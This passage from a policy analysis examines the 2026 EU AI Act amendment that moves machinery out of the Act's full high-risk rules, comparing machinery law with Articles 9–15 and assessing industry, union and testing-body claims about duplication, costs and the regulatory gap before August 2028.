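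Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within two months, and either can extend that period by another two. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to adopt the act by about the start of April 2028, and manufacturers might then have only a few months to prepare for the final text. Neither Article 8 nor recital 42 provides a fallback if the Commission is late, so machinery would stay in Section B and only the existing safety requirements would apply to its AI.

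Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, call the wait a "two-year limbo". But the same amendment postponed the high-risk rules for all Annex I products from August 2027 to August 2028, so machinery makers would have had no earlier duties even if machinery had stayed in Section A. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and from then a notified body must examine "self-evolving" safety functions.

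Under Article 111(2) of the AI Act, a manufacturer may keep selling a type of high-risk system that was already on the market before the rules applied, as long as its design does not change significantly. This exemption applies only to the AI Act's own requirements, so a forklift maker who wants to keep selling a 2027 model after August 2028 would seem to need a similar rule in the delegated act.

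Standards for the new requirements will also take time. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, a new paragraph in Article 20 of the Machinery Regulation lets manufacturers use those written for the AI Act. A high-risk system that follows them is presumed to meet the AI requirements in Annex III. While no harmonised standards are available, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

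### The change to "safety component"

Article 3(14) still covers components that perform a safety function and components whose failure endangers people or property. The amendment adds that a component performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, automation or quality control, for example. Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

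The amendment narrows what counts as a safety component less in practice than on paper. The crop-spraying AI in the Commission's example has no safety function, but it remains a safety component if a malfunction could injure someone nearby. The forklift's wear predictor is also treated much as before.

### VDMA's April demands and the enacted text

| VDMA's demand | Enacted text | Result |
|---|---|---|
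| Move the Machinery Regulation to Section B | Moved | Won |
| Preferably, merge Sections A and B | Only machinery moved | Lost |
| No added wording on health and safety requirements | The Commission must add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation | Lost |
| The AI Act yields automatically to more specific product law | No such rule; the Commission can limit individual duties, but only for Section A products | Lost, but no longer needed for machinery |
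| Delegated rather than implementing acts for limiting duties | Delegated acts | Won, with no effect on machinery |
| Align "safety component" with machinery law | Safety function tied to intended purpose; VDMA's additional words left out | Partly won |
| Free choice of assessment procedure | Confirmed for Section A products; the Machinery Regulation decides for machines | Partly won |

The new requirements will go into the annex VDMA had referred lawmakers to. How closely the delegated act follows the AI Act will largely determine whether VDMA gets the substantial simplification it wanted or the halfway solution it warned against.

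The final Article 43(3) only partly secures manufacturers' choice of assessment procedure. It contains the assurance VDMA supported, that manufacturers need not use a notified body merely because a product includes high-risk AI. But it also keeps the condition VDMA wanted to loosen, that manufacturers can self-assess only if they also follow standards for the AI requirements. The final text omits the phrase "other recognised means".

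Article 43(3) no longer applies to machinery, but the Machinery Regulation has a similar condition. The maker of a hand-loaded metal press may self-assess only if harmonised standards cover every relevant safety requirement. Once the delegated act adds AI requirements to Annex III, they will presumably count as relevant for a press with a high-risk AI safety component. The new paragraph in Article 20 allows the maker to use AI Act standards to show that the press meets those requirements, but does not mention the choice of assessment procedure. If the standards are still incomplete in August 2028, the maker may need a notified body.

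## The case for keeping machinery under the AI Act, and the points in dispute

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which speaks for 45 million workers, opposed moving machinery out of the AI Act's full high-risk rules. In an article published two weeks after the amendment took effect, Ståhl and Romani illustrated ETUC's case with the example of a forklift whose AI is meant to detect people and brake. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the AI fails to recognise the person, and the driver has to stop the truck. Nobody can tell afterwards whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault, because the truck kept no record.

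Ståhl and Romani argue that workers need safety AI that performs reliably in real working conditions and whose failures can be traced. The AI Act had binding duties on data governance, bias, cybersecurity and quality management, and they see no equivalent in the Machinery Regulation. They add that the Act already contained ways to avoid duplicate paperwork. They consider the move an avoidable risk because nobody yet knows how fully the Commission will transfer the safeguards.

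They also fear that narrowing the definition of "safety component" further could exclude AI-supported braking. The July 2026 definition does not exclude it, because its purpose is to prevent injury.

### TÜV AI.Lab's comparison of product laws

A group of testing companies made a more detailed case in March 2026, as Parliament prepared to move every law in Section A to Section B. Their *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* ("Analysis of AI requirements in EU legislation and effects of a sector exit"; TÜV AI.Lab, 2026) examined whether those laws already regulated AI.

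TÜV AI.Lab argues that AI differs from conventional software because it depends heavily on its training data, its outputs are hard to predict or explain, and a small change in the input can cause a serious error. Badly chosen training data can do harm in a lift, a toy or a medical device, so TÜV AI.Lab wants one law to deal with the problem across all types of product.

It searched the law for each of the twelve product sectors in Section A for any mention of AI, self-evolving systems, autonomous systems or similar concepts, then judged how far that law addressed risks specific to AI. It found no AI requirements in eleven sectors and only partial ones in machinery, and concluded that the move would in effect deregulate high-risk AI.

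The count of eleven out of twelve is weaker evidence than it seems, because a law can cover a risk without naming the technology behind it. The rule that a fault in a machine's control system must not create a hazard applies to a neural network as much as to a relay. VDMA and its allies rely on broad rules of this kind, and searching for AI terms is not a way to tell whether they are adequate. The detailed findings on machinery are more useful.

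Both sides have money at stake. Testing companies, including the five TÜV companies that own TÜV AI.Lab, earn money from mandatory tests, while manufacturers save money when fewer tests are required. But the testing companies' direct stake in machinery is smaller than this suggests, because the Machinery Regulation lists which machines need a notified body and the amendment did not change that list. ETUC has no comparable commercial interest, but its members are the people a faulty machine would injure.

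### Does machinery law already cover the risks of AI?

The table compares the safety requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation with Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act. It uses Annex III as it stands before the Commission adds the new AI requirements.

| AI Act | Closest rule in machinery law | Does the rule cover a frozen model? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | Risk assessment of the whole machine, including hazards from self-evolving behaviour | Yes, through the general assessment |
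| Article 10, data governance | No rule in Annex III on the quality of training data | No |
| Article 11, technical documentation | Technical file, required elsewhere in the Regulation | Yes |
| Article 12, logging | Record of safety-related decisions for self-evolving systems; log of interventions and safety-software versions for all control systems | Only the general log |
| Article 13, instructions | General instructions for use; ergonomic rules for interaction with self-evolving machines | Only the general instructions |
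| Article 14, human oversight | Ability to correct a self-evolving machine; special rules for autonomous mobile machines | Only in autonomous mobile machines |
| Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Control systems that stay safe despite faults and attacks; no separate accuracy rule | Mostly |

Training data is the clearest difference between the AI Act and machinery law. A defender of machinery law can argue that the result matters more than the method. If a forklift's detector misses crouching workers because its maker trained it only on people standing up, the truck is unsafe, and the maker has already broken the general duty to reduce risks. But nobody can test a detector on every posture, load and lighting condition before sale. Knowing which images the maker used helps an inspector predict where the detector will fail, so Article 10 of the AI Act adds a safeguard.

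It is less clear whether machinery law deals adequately with unpredictable behaviour. The law requires safe control systems whatever the technology, but its rules on faults suit broken parts and coding errors. An AI detector can miss a person even when its hardware and software work as built. The general risk assessment still covers that danger, but it gives the manufacturer little guidance on how accurate the model must be.

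Machinery law requires logs of safety-related decisions only for self-evolving AI systems. TÜV AI.Lab reads the AI-specific rules as excluding fully trained models, and considers this exclusion especially important in practice. Cristal Standards agrees that most deployed models no longer change, but reads the Regulation as applying based on what a system is capable of, not only on when it learns. Under that reading, the rules would cover many more machines.

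If TÜV AI.Lab is right, the AI Act would have missed many of the same machines. It might have missed the forklift in ETUC's example, because a frozen model built into a forklift would not have been high-risk under the 2024 text. The Act would have helped mainly with frozen models in products such as metal presses and separately sold people detectors, and only under the Commission's broad reading of Article 6(1).

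### The request to postpone machinery law's AI rules

Some manufacturers' associations had asked for more time to comply with the AI rules in machinery law itself. Their *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (September 2025) asked the Commission to delay the notified-body check on self-evolving AI until at least 24 months after official guidance had settled which systems the term covers. It also asked to postpone the logging duty and the duty to protect machines against tampering until 11 December 2027.

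*Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, an article by IBF Solutions, which sells CE-marking software, names the statement's four signatories as CECIMO, FEM and the European associations for construction and garden equipment. VDMA did not sign. The signatories argued that the meaning of "self-evolving" affects how engineers design the deeper layers of a machine, so manufacturers cannot easily adjust if the term is clarified late.

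The request is hard to reconcile with the claim that machinery law already had AI under control, since industry groups wanted to suspend some of the rules that supported the claim. But they asked for time and clarity, not repeal, and VDMA did not sign the document, so it cannot be held to it. The associations also dropped the AI part within months. *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation*, published in January 2026 on the website of CEMA, the European farm machinery association, asks only for a delay on cybersecurity. According to IBF Solutions, the associations gave no reason for the change.

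ETUC opposed the request in November 2025, arguing that the Regulation set out the requirements for self-evolving machines clearly and sufficiently. It also argued that authorities could still approve notified bodies without harmonised standards, by reviewing their procedures, checking their staff's competence and having them test model systems.

ETUC's position changed somewhat over the next nine months. In November it defended the outside check, and in August it asked what requirements the AI must meet in that check, so the two statements are partly compatible. But Ståhl and Romani list cybersecurity among the duties missing from machinery law, whereas ETUC had earlier praised the Regulation for requiring machines to withstand cyberattacks. Their complaint about training data is much stronger.

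### Was there duplication?

The 2026 amendment gives two different answers on whether the AI Act overlaps with product law. In recital 37, the European Union's lawmakers state that the Act addresses risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and complements the product laws in Annex I "without duplicating them". In recital 42, they justify the decision to move machinery partly by the possibility that the AI Act and machinery law overlap.

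The recitals do not quite contradict each other, because two laws can have different purposes and still require some of the same work from a manufacturer. But recital 37 makes no exception for machinery. In recital 5, the lawmakers also accept that a product law may protect people as well as the AI Act does, in which case the Commission can limit the matching duty in the Act. Recitals explain a law and do not bind anyone by themselves, so neither side can settle the dispute by quoting one.

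"Double regulation" also combines complaints about duplicated requirements, where both laws demand the same safeguard, and duplicated assessments, where a manufacturer has to prove compliance twice. A company could face either problem without the other. VDMA's April 2026 paper proposed addressing the first with a rule giving precedence to more specific product law, and the second with new wording on the choice of assessment procedure.

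The complaint about assessments is the weaker one, because the 2024 text already combined both laws in one procedure. DIGITALEUROPE nevertheless announced in May 2026 that manufacturers would "no longer face double conformity assessment". It cited a December 2022 Commission press release about the Machinery Regulation, which cannot show what the AI Act required because it appeared more than a year before Parliament approved the Act. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, likewise presents the end of a separate AI assessment as a benefit of the move.

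The complaint had a practical basis because too few notified bodies were approved to assess AI. The amendment addresses this shortage for products still in Section A. Testing bodies can submit a single application where the product law provides for one, and bodies already approved under product law may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026. Machinery makers would have had the same help if their products had stayed in Section A.

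The complaint about requirements has more support. The AI Act and machinery law both cover risk assessment, documentation, cybersecurity and, for self-evolving systems, the logging of decisions. Only the AI Act covers data governance, so VDMA's term fits only some of the Act's requirements. The overlap is greatest for self-evolving systems because machinery law has the most rules for them.

Companies' own accounts are consistent with this but contain little about machines. For *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) interviewed 15 companies and civil society groups in September and October 2025 and held a workshop with 15 participants. They concluded that overlapping EU laws troubled companies more than the AI Act itself did.

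The clearest examples of overlap came from other sectors. The online bank N26 put the overlap between the Act's conformity assessment and German banking rules at about 90%. The forklift maker Jungheinrich complained about the volume of paperwork, "20 or 50 required documents" to produce and update, rather than about repetition. Hacker and colleagues say the Act and machinery law overlap in manufacturing but do not identify a specific duty that a machine maker would have had to meet twice.

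The researchers chose participants to represent a range of views, so the interviews cannot show how common a problem is. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the work with support from the German AI Association. Co-author Robert Kilian sits on that association's board and runs CertifAI, an AI testing company, so he has ties to both AI developers and the testing business.

### What would compliance have cost?

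The most quoted figure comes from DIGITALEUROPE, which said on 7 May 2026 that moving machinery would save a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in "duplicative" costs in the first year. It cited *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which drew on interviews with 23 organisations about the technical standards for the AI Act.

Kilian and colleagues do not give that total in their section on compliance costs. They report several separate estimates:

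- AI providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10% to 20% of the founders' or managers' time, which the authors call a significant burden for a start-up with fewer than 20 employees.
- One medical technology company expected certification to cost more than €200,000.
- Legal technology companies reported costs of €200,000 to €300,000 a year.

A footnote in DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), a letter sent in March, attributes the figure to staff, certification and management time. Staff and certification come to about €300,000. For management time to account for the other €300,000, the managers would have to cost the company between €1.5 million and €3 million a year, which is implausible for a small start-up. DIGITALEUROPE may have included other costs, but the footnote does not show the calculation.

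Calling the costs "duplicative" is a bigger problem, because the interviewees were estimating the cost of complying with the AI Act, not the cost of doing the same work under two laws. None of the figures came from a machinery maker. One manufacturing company told Kilian and colleagues that it had assigned significant staff to AI Act compliance, but they give no figure. Many machinery makers can also assess their own products and would not have needed a certificate costing €200,000.

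The March letter also cites the Commission's original impact assessment, which put the cost for a small or medium-sized firm at up to €319,000 initially and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. This estimate is a better starting point, but it too is a maximum for the whole AI Act. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* combines the two sources into a range of €320,000 to €600,000 for a company with 50 workers. Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry* attributes the same range to DIGITALEUROPE, so the two articles do not independently confirm it.

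In Hacker and colleagues' interviews, companies described high costs and scarce staff, and some said they avoided high-risk AI altogether, but the October white paper contains no cost estimate in euros. Manufacturers can produce cost figures for machines when they need them. According to IBF Solutions, the 2026 request on cybersecurity, which concerns a different set of rules, contained an estimate of more than €1 million per platform architecture for compliance.

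The cost was probably substantial for small machinery makers, but nobody has shown how much of it was duplicated. A manufacturer with an existing quality system could have added the AI duties to it. The amendment lets all small and medium-sized firms use a simplified quality management system, which previously only the smallest could do, and this would have reduced costs even if machinery had stayed under the AI Act. DIGITALEUROPE's claim that the move "eliminates" the costs is premature, since similar requirements are due to return through machinery law in 2028.

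### Does the move leave a gap before August 2028?

TÜV AI.Lab predicted a regulatory vacuum of five to ten years at best under Parliament's plan, which would have moved all the laws out of Section A without obliging anyone to write AI rules into them. It expected lawmakers to finish the changes in 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, with the new rules applying from the early to mid-2030s. The forecast no longer fits machinery, because the final amendment imposes a deadline there and lets the Commission act without a full legislative procedure.

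Ståhl and Romani's "two-year limbo" is closer to the enacted law, but the move did not cause the wait. Raposo notes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that makers of other products also have until August 2028. EUROGIP points out that machinery law's existing safety requirements still apply in full in the meantime.

The move did make preparation harder. A lift maker can already read the requirements that will apply in 2028, while a forklift maker must wait for the Commission's text. The forklift maker can prepare by following the AI Act's articles and any standards written for them, since the new rules must reflect the relevant parts of the Act. But Ståhl and Romani are right that a standard cannot create a protection missing from the law. If the Commission left out data governance, for example, manufacturers could ignore the standard on it.

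If the Commission missed the deadline, lift makers would have to meet AI requirements while machinery makers would not. To prevent this, Hacker and colleagues had proposed in October 2025 that any sector whose law lacked the necessary AI update by 2 August 2028 would automatically return to Section A. Lawmakers adopted the date but not the automatic return.

A weak delegated act would be harder to correct than a late one. Parliament and the Council can block the Commission's text but cannot rewrite it. If they blocked it shortly before the deadline, machinery would have no new AI requirements until the Commission wrote another version, so they would have a reason to accept a text they consider too weak. An early draft would leave time for a second attempt, which is the best argument for ETUC's demand that the Commission publish a timetable with milestones and act well before 2028.
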